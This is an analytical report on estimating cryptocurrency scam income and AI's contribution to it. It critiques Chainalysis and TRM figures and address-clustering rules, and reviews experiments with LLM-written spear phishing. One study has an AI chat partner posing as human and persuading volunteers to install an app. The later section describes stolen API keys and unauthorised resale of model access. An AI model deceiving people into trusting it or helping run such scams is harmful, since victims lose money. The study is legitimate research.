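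If Cal reports C and the analyst applies the joint-payment rule to it, step 8 adds T and the trader's $40,000, and the estimate rises to $48,500. The analyst should count only the $8,500 that arrived at C, but this requires knowing that C is an account at an exchange, which the ledger does not show. If Cal tells nobody about C, the analyst has no reason to connect it with the scammer based on the transfers in the table.

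### How far method and coverage change the estimate

Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) measured these errors on real cases in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*. Five earlier studies had estimated that CryptoLocker, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, took in between $310,000 and $1.1 million. The studies used different seeds, methods and dates, so it was hard to tell why they disagreed. Gomez and colleagues built a tool that could reproduce the methods of 12 earlier studies, and ran 15 combinations of rules and filters on the same seeds up to the same date.

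Direct payments to the first two seeds totaled about $12,500, and the joint-payment rule raised the estimate to $528,000. When the researchers added two more seeds from another study, the same rule gave $26 billion. One of the new seeds was an account at an exchange, and the other belonged to a huge group that the rule had merged by mistake. Counting only direct payments to those two seeds reduced the estimate to $12 million, and keeping only payments that matched known ransom amounts and dates reduced it to $313,000. The researchers doubted that the extra seeds were connected to CryptoLocker.

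The researchers found similar problems in a larger collection of 8,816 seeds from six kinds of crime. Leaving out transfers between addresses in the same group cut the total, measured in bitcoins, by 76%. Fewer than 1% of the seeds were accounts at exchanges, but overlooking even a few of them could greatly inflate an estimate. For giveaway scams, which typically promise to double whatever people send, a list of known exchanges missed five groups of addresses. Correcting this error reduced the estimated income from $6.1 billion to $12.2 million.

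The rule for identifying change did even worse, putting seeds from 91 of 141 criminal groups into a single cluster of 543 million addresses, along with exchanges and gambling sites. The researchers advise against using it. A more careful version may be safer, since the improved change rule in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) raised the measured flow from darknet markets to exchanges by only 13.8%.

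Gomez and colleagues chose DeadBolt, ransomware that attacked internet-connected storage drives, to measure the effect of missing addresses because they could find nearly all of its payment addresses. Two internet-scanning services had recorded 4,997 of them, but only 34 had received a victim's payment, for a total of $63,000. The joint-payment rule added nothing, because the criminals had not yet moved the money.

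However, DeadBolt sent each paying victim the decryption key through the Bitcoin ledger, in a transfer with an unusual format. The researchers searched 15 months of the ledger for that format and found about 2,500 addresses with payments worth $2.47 million, 39 times the first estimate. To check the method, they confirmed that it found all 155 addresses for which the Dutch police had earlier tricked the criminals into releasing keys.

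Few scams are so easy to identify, and most estimates start with less data than the scanners provided. The median criminal group in the collection had one seed address, and for 40% of groups the joint-payment rule found no further addresses. Those groups moved money out of one address at a time, perhaps to avoid this kind of tracing.

All these results are for Bitcoin, which is no longer the main currency of crypto fraud. According to *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, an announcement by another large tracing firm, TRM Labs, 84% of verified payments to fraud in 2025 were in stablecoins, whose value usually follows the dollar. Stablecoins mostly run on ledgers where each ordinary transfer has a single sending address, so the joint-payment rule is of little use. Double counting, unrecognised exchange accounts and missing addresses can still distort the totals.

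### Totals that grow after publication

Chainalysis publishes the best-known estimates of criminal income in cryptocurrency, and it revises them upward as it identifies more addresses.

| Estimate | First published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| All illicit volume, 2023 | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion |
| All illicit volume, 2024 | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion |
| Scams, 2024 | $9.9 billion | $12 billion |
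| Scams, 2025 | At least $14 billion | Projected to exceed $17 billion |

The firm's annual review, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), attributes much of the revision for 2023 to criminal organisations such as vendors on Huione Guarantee, an online marketplace that serves scammers. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* gives the revised total for 2024.

Some of the growth comes from changes in what Chainalysis counts. It used to include only addresses for which it had documents showing the owner. In 2024 it began adding suspected addresses for some types of crime, with confidence ranging from "likely" to "almost certain". It also added $8.7 billion in claims by creditors of the exchange FTX to its 2022 total after a court convicted FTX's former chief executive of fraud.

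These revisions make it easy to misread a trend. The Chainalysis chapter on scams that Asia Times republished gives a total of at least $14 billion for 2025, compared with a revised $12 billion for 2024. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* attributes this 17% rise to AI. But Chainalysis had an extra year to identify scam addresses for the 2024 figure. Comparing the first estimate for each year, $9.9 billion and $14 billion, gives a rise of 41%. That could also be wrong if the firm was better at finding scams in the second year than in the first.

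The $17 billion is a projection. Chainalysis's annual estimates have grown by an average of 24% between one report and the next, and adding 24% to $14 billion gives about $17.4 billion. The method worked well for scams in 2024, when the firm projected $12.4 billion and later found $12 billion. It was less accurate for all illicit volume that year, which the firm projected at about $51 billion and later revised to $57.2 billion. In the Senate testimony, Burns Koven gave $17 billion as the estimated total for 2025. A careful user would quote the $14 billion the firm had found and give the projection separately.

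None of these totals is an estimate of AI misuse, but *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the whole $14 billion to scams that used AI. The entry's summary was written by AI.

The amounts scammers receive on-chain also differ from what victims lose. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* describes a victim in the American Midwest who paid $15,000 into Bitcoin ATMs on a scammer's instructions. After the machines' fees, only about $13,000 appeared on the ledger.

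### Why TRM's figure is so much higher

TRM Labs reports that fraud schemes received about $35 billion in 2025, two and a half times the amount Chainalysis had found and twice the amount it projected. The firms' totals for all illicit activity are almost the same, at $158 billion for TRM Labs and $154 billion for Chainalysis, so they evidently categorize the activity differently.

The gap appears to be recent. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) compares the two firms' estimates of scams in 2024 with a third figure, and the percentages imply about $9.9 billion for Chainalysis and $10.7 billion for TRM. TRM's estimate then more than tripled to $35 billion for 2025, while Chainalysis's rose by 41%. Fraud itself is unlikely to have grown as much as TRM's estimate. TRM partly credits the rise in its total for all illicit activity to better attribution, which identified activity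 it had previously missed. New or reclassified addresses are therefore a more likely explanation for most of the gap than a definition that has always been broader.

Firms' definitions could still affect their totals. Investment frauds often pay some money back to keep people interested. A victim who puts in $1,000, withdraws $1,200 and then puts the $1,200 back has sent $2,200 but lost $1,000. A firm that classes more of these schemes as fraud, or counts everything sent to them rather than only net losses, will report a higher total. Firms may also require different levels of certainty before counting an address, and may classify money passing from a scammer to a launderer as fraud, laundering or both.

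The firms disagree even more about laundering. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites a Chainalysis figure of more than $16 billion passing through Chinese money-laundering networks in 2025. It also cites a TRM figure of more than $100 billion for what it treats as the same networks. *Tracing firms say Binance's clean up claims left out key crime stats*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that the exchange Binance defended leaving hacks and ransomware out of its own figures by saying that data providers define them differently. Binance had an obvious interest in a low figure, but providers' definitions do differ.

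The two firms publish their totals without the underlying addresses, so outsiders can't work out how much each explanation contributes to the difference. One way to find out would be to give both firms the same random sample of addresses and compare their labels. Gomez and colleagues recommend that researchers release their seed addresses and publish two estimates, one for direct payments to those addresses and one for payments to the wider group. If the tracing firms did the same, outsiders could see much more easily where the totals diverge.

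### The 500% rise in AI-enabled scams

TRM has also stated that AI-enabled scams rose by 500%, to six times their earlier level. We can't interpret this figure without knowing whether TRM counted scams, victims' reports, addresses, dollars or something else. TRM's announcement of its 2026 report refers only to a "sharp rise in AI-enabled scam activity" and gives no starting number or rule for deciding which scams qualify.

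The rule matters because the ledger looks the same whether or not the scammer used a deepfake to persuade the victim to pay, so evidence of AI use has to come from elsewhere. Victims' reports miss the many cases in which the victim never realised that AI was involved, and such reports will increase as people hear more about deepfakes. Another source is an on-chain link to a seller of AI tools, but this misses scammers who use free tools or pay by card. Chainalysis, for example, identified likely customers of a "face-changing" service by looking for payments that matched its $200 price. Such a payment suggests that a scammer bought the tool, but doesn't show which victims the scammer used it on.

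Better detection alone could produce the whole increase. If there were 1,000 AI-enabled scams in each of two years, and analysts recognised 50 in the first year and 300 in the second, the recorded number would rise by 500% while the actual number stayed the same. If scammers did adopt AI but took no more money than before, the number of AI-enabled scams could rise sixfold with no increase in harm attributable to AI.

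A later TRM measure shows a much smaller increase. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports that TRM's index of AI use in crypto crime had reached 54 out of 100 in August, up 40% in a year. That implies a level of about 39 the year before, from which an index capped at 100 can rise by at most about 160%, so it cannot be measuring the same thing as the earlier 500% figure. Neither number should go into an estimate of harm until TRM explains how it classifies a scam as AI-enabled and whether it applied the same test in both years.

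### Checks on the tracing firms

The firms that publish these totals also sell tracing tools. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) note that US law enforcement agencies pay such firms millions of dollars a year, and large crime figures presumably help justify the spending. But the firms also have major contracts with cryptocurrency businesses, according to ICIJ, and those customers would rather see small figures. It is hard to say whether these incentives together bias the totals upward or downward.

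The best independent check of Chainalysis's labels is *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025), which compared them with records from three criminal services that the authorities had seized: BestMixer, which disguised the origin of customers' coins, and the darknet markets Hansa and Wall Street Market. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, but coverage varied widely. According to Marrinan, Chainalysis had found 25% of BestMixer's addresses, 79% of Hansa's and 95% of Wall Street Market's.

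Anyone quoting the study should report each service's false positive rate with that service's coverage. Chainalysis' product page, *Blockchain Intelligence*, combines figures from two services when it advertises a false positive rate of about 0.01% with 95% coverage. In the study, the false positive rate was 0.01% for BestMixer, with only 25% coverage, and 0.11% for Wall Street Market, with 95% coverage.

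If coverage of scam income varied as widely, the true total behind the $14 billion that Chainalysis found in 2025 could be anywhere from $15 billion to $57 billion. TRM's $35 billion is well inside that range. This is only a rough illustration, since the study covered no scams and measured shares of addresses rather than of money. But it suggests that incomplete coverage alone could explain the gap between the firms. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changes over time, and that adding a second tracing firm made it harder to generalise from the results.

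*How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the joint-payment rule by itself against records that European cryptocurrency businesses had to supply by law. Among the reported addresses, the rule never grouped those from different businesses, and it correctly linked 71% of the pairs that belonged together, though one large business accounted for much of this success. Across the full groups, including addresses that no business had reported, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. This means that about a third of what the rule grouped together demonstrably belonged together, and that it found less than half of what it should have. Some of the apparent errors may be gaps in the records, but an analyst using a free tool that relies on this rule should not assume that it is as accurate as Chainalysis.

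Researchers sometimes check one firm's data against another's. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of ransomware, checked 1,013 payment addresses against a second firm's data and found only eight apparent mistakes. This suggests that false positives are rare, although two firms that took a label from the same public report could share the same error. The comparison also can't detect payments that both firms missed.

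Courts have also examined the tools, most thoroughly in the US case against Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted in 2024 of laundering money through the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. The government's experts had used Chainalysis software to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to the service. At a 2023 hearing, a senior Chainalysis investigator could not point to scientific evidence of the software's accuracy, according to CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023). TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, which is critical of the ruling, reports that the judge refused the defence's request to inspect the source code. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis the Theranos of Blockchain Forensics* reports that an expert from the rival firm CipherTrace argued that grouping addresses by behaviour was error-prone.

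The judge in Sterlingov's trial admitted the blockchain analysis even though the software had no compiled error rate and had not been peer reviewed. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes the evidence that supported the software's reliability. Exchanges' records had regularly confirmed its attributions in earlier investigations. It had also correctly identified Bitcoin Fog in undercover transactions, and a cooperating defendant who reviewed a set of grouped addresses found 99.9146% of them correct. These checks mostly concern addresses that the software had already labelled, so they support a low false positive rate but provide little evidence of how many addresses it misses. Prosecutors also had forum posts, internet records and material found in Sterlingov's possession. A worldwide scam total includes too many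 addresses to corroborate each one with evidence like this.

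## Testing whether AI raised the takings

Tracing can also reveal the payments scammers make, including those for AI tools. Chainalysis based the best-known claim about how much AI helps criminals on these payments. In January 2026 Burns Koven told a US Senate committee that scams with on-chain links to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without them. The vendors, many of them on Telegram, sell face-swap software, deepfake tools and language models. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes one product, Haotian AI, which replaces the user's face with someone else's during a live video call.

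If AI caused the whole gap, the linked scams would have taken about 78% less without it, and an analyst could use that share in the formula for attributable harm. The share would be zero if AI caused none of the gap.

### Nine times the money from nine times the payments

| | Link to an AI vendor | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total takings | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
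| Median daily income | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |
| Daily income divided by daily transfers | $138 | $133 | 1.04 |

The first three rows come from the testimony, and the last is calculated by division. Linked scams had about nine times the daily income of the others, but they also received about nine times as many payments, so income per payment was nearly the same.

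Burns Koven took the larger number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once, and the larger dollar volume as a sign that it makes the larger scams more persuasive. But the extra transfers account for almost all of the extra dollars. If "more persuasive" means that each victim sends more money, these figures are no evidence of that.

It could also mean that a larger share of the people scammers approach end up paying. That would increase the number of transfers, but so would approaching more people, and the ledger records only those who paid. A group gets 100 payments whether it contacts 10,000 people and persuades 1% of them or contacts 1,000 and persuades 10%.

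The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the result as 4.5 times the revenue on about nine times the activity, and concludes that the scams were reaching more people and "converting more of them". The two ratios can't be combined, because the 4.5 refers to a scam's total takings and the nine to its daily transfers. If they could be, they would mean that each payment brought in about half as much.

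The $138 and $133 are also unreliable, because each is a median divided by an average. Suppose three scams take $100, $500 and $10,000 a day, in one, five and 20 payments. Dividing the median income of $500 by the average of 8.7 payments gives $58 per payment, but the true average is $408. The Chainalysis report that Asia Times republished puts the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, about 20 times the figures in the table, so neither is a realistic payment size. The division shows only that the published numbers contain no sign of larger payments. Chainalysis could settle the question by publishing the median payment for each group.

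The averages in the first row have a similar problem. At $518 a day, a scam would need almost four years to take $719,000. Presumably few scams last that long, so a small number of very large scams probably pull up the average for the unlinked group, and a typical unlinked scam likely takes much less.

### How selection could produce the gap

Criminal groups choose whether to buy AI, and the groups that buy it may already have been larger. Suppose there are 1,000 scam groups and AI has no effect on their takings. Large groups take $5 million each and small ones take $500,000.

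| | Large groups | Small groups | Average takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups with a link to an AI vendor | 60 | 40 | $3.2 million |
| 900 groups without one | 45 | 855 | $0.73 million |

The averages for these invented groups match Chainalysis's almost exactly, although AI did not raise any group's takings. The only difference is that 60% of the linked groups are large, compared with 5% of the unlinked ones.

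The example does depend on large groups being much more likely to buy. In it, large groups are about 13 times as likely as small ones to have a link to an AI vendor (57% versus 4.5%). That is plausible for live face-swap software, which is useful mainly to groups whose staff talk to victims on video. Someone who sends out fake road-toll notices by text message has little reason to buy it. Burns Koven also reported that 76% of linked scams were in the top category for both daily income and number of transfers. We would expect this whether large groups buy more AI or AI helps groups grow.

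The type of scam could also be a confound. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building an emotional relationship and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Operators use face swaps on short video calls to convince victims that they are the person in the photographs. Romance-baiting groups are therefore more likely than most scam groups to buy from a face-swap vendor, and they would probably have high takings even without one.

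### A placebo test with phishing kits

A placebo test applies the same comparison to something that could not plausibly have a very large effect. If the comparison still shows one, the result must reflect something else.

Burns Koven's testimony contains two comparisons that can serve this purpose. Scams that used phishing kits (sets of ready-made fake websites and messaging tools) were 688 times more effective than regular scams "in dollar terms", and scams that used social media accounts bought in bulk were 238 times more effective. The average payment was only four times as large for the kits and twice as large for the accounts, so nearly all the difference came from the number of payments, which must have been about 172 times higher for the kits and 119 times higher for the accounts.

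According to the Chainalysis report, some phishing kits probably cost less than $500, and a leading vendor called Lighthouse received just over 7,000 deposits worth about $1.5 million in three years, or roughly $210 each. If a kit multiplied takings by 688, a scammer making $1,000 could buy one and expect to make $688,000, and it would be hard to explain why any regular scams were left. The difference more likely arises because organised groups buy kits and accounts, while the regular scams include many small or failed attempts.

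The same method makes bulk social media accounts look more than 50 times as effective as AI. Fake accounts and websites are imperfect placebos because they do help scammers. It is also unclear from the testimony whether "dollar terms" means total or daily takings. But if selection can help produce a multiple in the hundreds, a multiple of 4.5 is weak evidence that AI raised the takings.

A cleaner placebo would be a purchase that can't influence scam victims. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* reports that some merchants on the marketplaces where scammers buy their tools sell tasers and electrified shackles, which compounds use to control trafficked workers. Groups that buy shackles probably have higher takings than groups that don't, because only a large compound needs them. If Chainalysis can identify payments to these merchants, it could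 compare that gap in takings with the gap between groups that buy AI and groups that don't.

### Purchases that the ledger misses

Chainalysis can identify a scam's payment to an AI vendor only if it knows that the sending address belongs to a scam. The more of a group's addresses it knows, the more likely it is to find such a payment, and the more of the group's income it can count. As a result, groups with an identified AI payment would appear to earn more than the others even if all the groups were identical.

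Suppose 200 groups each take $5 million, spread evenly over 100 addresses per group, and each pays an AI vendor once from one of its addresses. For half of the groups, the analyst knows 60 of each group's 100 addresses and so records $3 million of income per group. For the other half, the analyst knows only five and records $250,000. On average, the analyst will find the AI payment for 60 of the first hundred groups and five of the second hundred. These 65 groups will have average recorded takings of $2.8 million, and the other 135 will have $1.1 million. AI users will therefore appear to take 2.6 times as much as non-users, even though all the groups took the same amount and bought AI.

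The other problem is that the group without a link includes scams that use free tools or pay by card, and Burns Koven acknowledged that many scams buy AI through traditional payment channels.

That group may include very few scams that don't use AI. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations between late 2024 and 2025, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on a victim's chat history. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, mostly in Southeast Asia, so the 34 don't represent scammers everywhere. But they came from the kind of operation that dominates the Chainalysis totals, and their ChatGPT subscriptions wouldn't appear in records of payments to Telegram vendors.

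Small operators can be heavy users of AI too. In May 2026 the security company Trend Micro found the exposed files of a lone fraudster who used Google's Gemini to write posts for a Telegram channel aimed at politically engaged Americans. The fraudster had cracked 29 website administrator accounts and broken into one company, but had emptied only one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concluded that AI increases an operation's scale but doesn't guarantee large-scale success. A comparison based on payments to Chinese vendors would probably count this case as a small scam without AI.

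Misclassifying AI users this way tends to hide a real effect. Suppose AI doubles a group's takings from $500,000 to $1 million, and 80% of the unlinked groups use AI bought by card. The unlinked groups would average $900,000, and the linked ones would appear to take only 11% more. Selection and uneven knowledge of addresses would make AI's effect look larger, while hidden card purchases would make it look smaller. The 4.5 could therefore be too high or too low, though the placebo comparisons suggest that it is too high. It also compares groups by whether they visibly paid a specialist AI vendor, not by whether they used AI at all, since nearly every group may have a chatbot.

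### Following the same group over time

Chainalysis already has the data to run a better test by comparing each group's income before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. This removes the effect of any difference in size that existed before the purchase. It also removes an advantage that long-lived groups have in the published comparison, where they have had more time both to earn money and to buy AI.

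The analyst still needs to compare buyers with similar groups that had not yet bought AI access. Suppose buyers' average income rises from $10,000 to $16,000 a week after the purchase, while average income in the comparison groups rises from $10,000 to $13,000 over the same weeks. Buyers' income would probably have reached $13,000 anyway, so AI may account for the remaining $3,000. That is a 23% increase over the expected $13,000, and 19% of the $16,000 they took in. Without the comparison groups, the estimated increase would have been 60%.

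Even this result could be misleading if groups buy AI when they are about to expand. A compound that hires 50 workers may buy 50 face-swap licences in the same week, and the workers would have raised its income without the software. If the buyers' income was already growing faster than that of the comparison groups in the months before the purchase, the purchase was probably part of an expansion that had already begun. Researchers can also check how soon income rose after the purchase. Romance-baiting takes weeks or months to produce a large payment, so a jump in income two days later is unlikely to come from victims whom the new tool helped to persuade.

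Before the purchase, the comparison groups should resemble the buyers in type of scam, age, income, number of known addresses and spending on other tools. A simple first step would be to take groups that bought phishing kits and compare those that also paid an AI vendor with those that did not, since all of them were organised enough to buy a kit. Matching can't account for what the ledger doesn't show, such as a manager's skill or plans to expand, and it won't identify groups that had been using a chatbot for a year before their first visible purchase.

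### Closures and holidays

A sudden closure is useful because scammers lose the tool on a date they did not choose. If a face-swap vendor shut down and its customers' takings fell, while those of other vendors' customers did not, that would be good evidence that the software had been bringing in money.

So far, closures have not cleanly ended supply. Chongluadao, a Vietnamese anti-scam organisation, reports that Haotian AI's official Telegram channel disappeared in December 2025, after *WIRED* asked Telegram about it. But the company continued to sell and update its software. An analyst who treated that date as the end of supply would probably find no fall in takings and might wrongly conclude that the software was useless. Before looking at takings, the analyst should check that payments to the vendor stopped. Even if they did, copies already installed may keep working.

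Closing a whole marketplace affects more groups, but it also removes services other than AI. In May 2025 the US Treasury began moving to cut Huione off from the financial system and Telegram banned thousands of Huione's channels. The company then announced that its marketplace, Huione Guarantee, would close. Such marketplaces also supply stolen personal data, social media accounts and money laundering, so a fall in takings could come from losing any of these. The merchants also moved quickly. Tom Robinson's article for RUSI describes how Huione encouraged them to switch to Tudou Guarantee, in which it owned a large stake. Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026, and a rival called Xinbi now handles $35 million a day.

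If half of the affected groups replace their AI tool within days, the measured fall in takings will be about half what it would have been if none had. A clear fall would therefore underestimate the tool's effect, while no fall could mean either that the tool hadn't raised takings or that all the groups had replaced it.

Chainalysis has used the timing of takings to study who is involved in romance-baiting scams. It adjusted for longer trends and the time of year, and found that since about 2022 takings have dropped during the seven-day public holiday for Chinese New Year. The date of the holiday moves by up to a month from year to year, so an ordinary seasonal pattern probably doesn't explain the drop. Chainalysis concluded that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important part in these scams, which seems reasonable.

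We can't tell from the holiday dip whether the scammers take the week off, the launderers stop accepting money, or some victims are celebrating too. Nor can we use the dip to measure the effect of AI, because the holiday interrupts human work and software use at the same time.

The dip could still help track automation. If AI systems took over the conversations with victims, they could keep working through the holiday, and the dip might shrink over the years. But it could also persist in a largely automated operation. Gressel and colleagues found that compounds hand victims over to senior staff to extract large sums, and payments would still fall if those staff were away. A chatbot outage would test the AI's contribution more directly, since it removes the AI while the staff keep working. Most outages last only hours, though, and would have little effect on payments that follow weeks of conversation.

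### Experiments with AI-written messages

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets a message written by AI, so the size of the criminal group can't distort the result. Most experiments so far have tested spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to one person to get them to click a link, and none has measured money lost to a scam.

Some studies don't measure clicks either. *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026) showed people phishing emails that they knew were fake, with four levels of detail about their workplace, and asked what they would do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared people's ratings of AI-written and real phishing emails, because sending personalised attacks to real targets raised ethical concerns. Such studies can help explain why a message seems believable, but to estimate harm, researchers need to know what people do when they don't realise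 they are looking at an example of phishing.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest field experiment. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For the personalised AI emails, a program searched the web for each person's address, wrote a profile from the results and composed a message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

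| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent there, but by emails delivered for its other rates. Whether AI or a person wrote the generic messages made almost no difference. Personalisation had a large effect, and the researchers report that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate.

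Part of that increase is also a selection effect. The program could personalise emails only for people with information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. As a check, the researchers sent generic emails to 547 people with online information, and 32 of them (5.9%) clicked, compared with 3.6% of people without online information. Among people with online information, the click rate was 10.4% for personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones, a ratio of about 1.8. Because the generic group had only 32 clicks, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5.

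*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, argues that the real effect is probably larger, because the researchers ran small models on their own machines and the staff had received training and a warning. The subject of the emails may also have affected the results, since the personalised messages were mostly about conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones offered a survey or a password reset.

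The effect of AI depends on what the attacker would have done without it. If the alternative was a generic email, the like-for-like result implies that about 44% of the clicks (plausibly 20% to 60%) would not have happened without AI personalisation. If the alternative was a skilled person writing each email, AI lowered the click rate by more than half. But AI cost about $0.03 per email, or $0.29 per click, while the human writer needed about 29 minutes of work per click. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore get far more clicks with AI, even though each email was less convincing. The Chainalysis figures are consistent with this, since linked scams received many more payments but not obviously larger ones. They are also consistent with the linked groups simply being bigger.

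*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between personalised and ordinary phishing. The experiment had 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 54% of those sent fully automated AI emails and 56% of those sent AI emails that a person had helped with. The paper came out in June 2026, but the experiment dates from 2024, and today's models are much more capable.

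Personalisation rather than AI authorship accounts for the increase in click rate from 12% to 54%. The 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that the control group received arbitrary phishing emails, and the human experts' emails achieved the same 54% as the AI's. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for AI and the experts could still differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The result is therefore compatible with the clear human advantage that Czybik and colleagues found with weaker models.

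Gressel and colleagues ran a test closer to a romance scam. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted over WhatsApp with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The AI, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, made typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. After the week, participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one (p = 0.007). Each partner then asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did.

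That is a difference of about ten people against four. Since the same people met both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of them installed both apps. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some people may have found the tool more useful.

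The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so a professional scammer might have done better. Ten of the 32 people who began the study also dropped out. The result still suggests that AI may build trust at least as well as an inexperienced operator. In the compound division that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff held the kind of text conversations that the AI carried out. But insiders said that using trafficked workers still cost less than paying for a model to replace them.

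## Working out who is behind a paid account

To compare criminals who buy AI with criminals who don't, we need to know who the buyers are. AI companies' billing records should help, because they include card payments, which a cryptocurrency ledger doesn't record. But a bill identifies only the account that owes the money, and someone other than the account holder may be using it.

### What a bill records

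A subscription bill shows the payer, the date and a fixed price, but not how much the subscriber used the model. An API bill does show usage, because AI companies charge for API use by the token, a small chunk of text. The bill typically lists the model, the period, the number of tokens and the amount due.

Neither kind of bill shows who made a request, why they made it, or what they did with the answer. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's server matches each request to an account by the credential sent with it. The server can't distinguish the account's owner from someone who stole the credential.

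An AI company's logs are more detailed than its bills. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) assume in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the company logs the input, output, time, session and account for each call to the model. But the company sees only what passes between the customer's program and the model. If the program sends one answer to a hundred people, the log contains only one answer. The victims see the messages but not which model or account they came from.

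Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link a scam program to the account it uses. An investigator exchanging messages with the program includes an unusual phrase, such as a made-up reference number, and asks the AI company to search its logs from around that time for the phrase. If the program passed the message to the model, the search finds the account. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator was not trying to avoid detection. For operators who rewrite incoming messages, the researchers used details the program needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone.

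An analyst could use the same method to estimate what share of a sample of scam conversations runs through a given company's model, which bills don't show. But the method works only if the company cooperates and the conversation is still under way, and it can't detect a model running on the scammer's own computer. A successful search also identifies only an account, and the account's owner may know nothing about the scam.

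### When the payer is not the user

| Situation | Who pays the AI company | Who uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | The key's owner | The thief, or people who buy access from the thief |
| Stolen card | The cardholder, unless the bank reverses the charge | Whoever opened the account, or their customers |
| Virtual card | The account holder, under a card number that may reveal little | The account holder, or their customers |
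| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's customers |
| Shared company account | The employer | Any employee with access |
| App built on another company's model | The app's maker | The app's users |

A virtual card is a card number for online payments with no plastic card. Many honest people use them, so paying with one is weak evidence of fraud. Most company accounts and apps are also lawful. If one of a firm's 200 employees writes scam messages at work, the bank sees only the firm's monthly payment. The AI company may be able to narrow the search if each employee has a separate login or key.

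Resellers separate the payer from the user most completely. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a 2026 paper on such intermediaries, describes how the customer sends a request with a credential from the intermediary. The intermediary then picks one of its own accounts with the AI company, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. The paper notes that the intermediary also keeps its own usage record, which is the only record that connects the request to the customer. One customer's requests may pass through many accounts, each of which may also carry requests from other customers.

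Some of these businesses, such as OpenRouter, operate openly. *KeyPooling* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's tokens in May 2026. Others sell access without the AI company's permission, often to people in countries it does not serve. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large market in access to Anthropic's Claude models at as little as 10% of the official price. Some sellers split a $200 monthly subscription among several users, and others use free trial credit or accounts opened with stolen cards. Qian found it difficult to verify how much of the supply depends on stolen cards. Willison (2026) adds other sources, including companies' unprotected customer-support bots and buyers who reverse card payments after using the service.

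Most of the resellers' customers seem to want cheap access for ordinary work. Qian describes them as developers, academics, students and hobbyists. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The people running 15 of the resellers did not clearly identify themselves. A payment to an anonymous reseller is therefore poor evidence that the customer intends harm.

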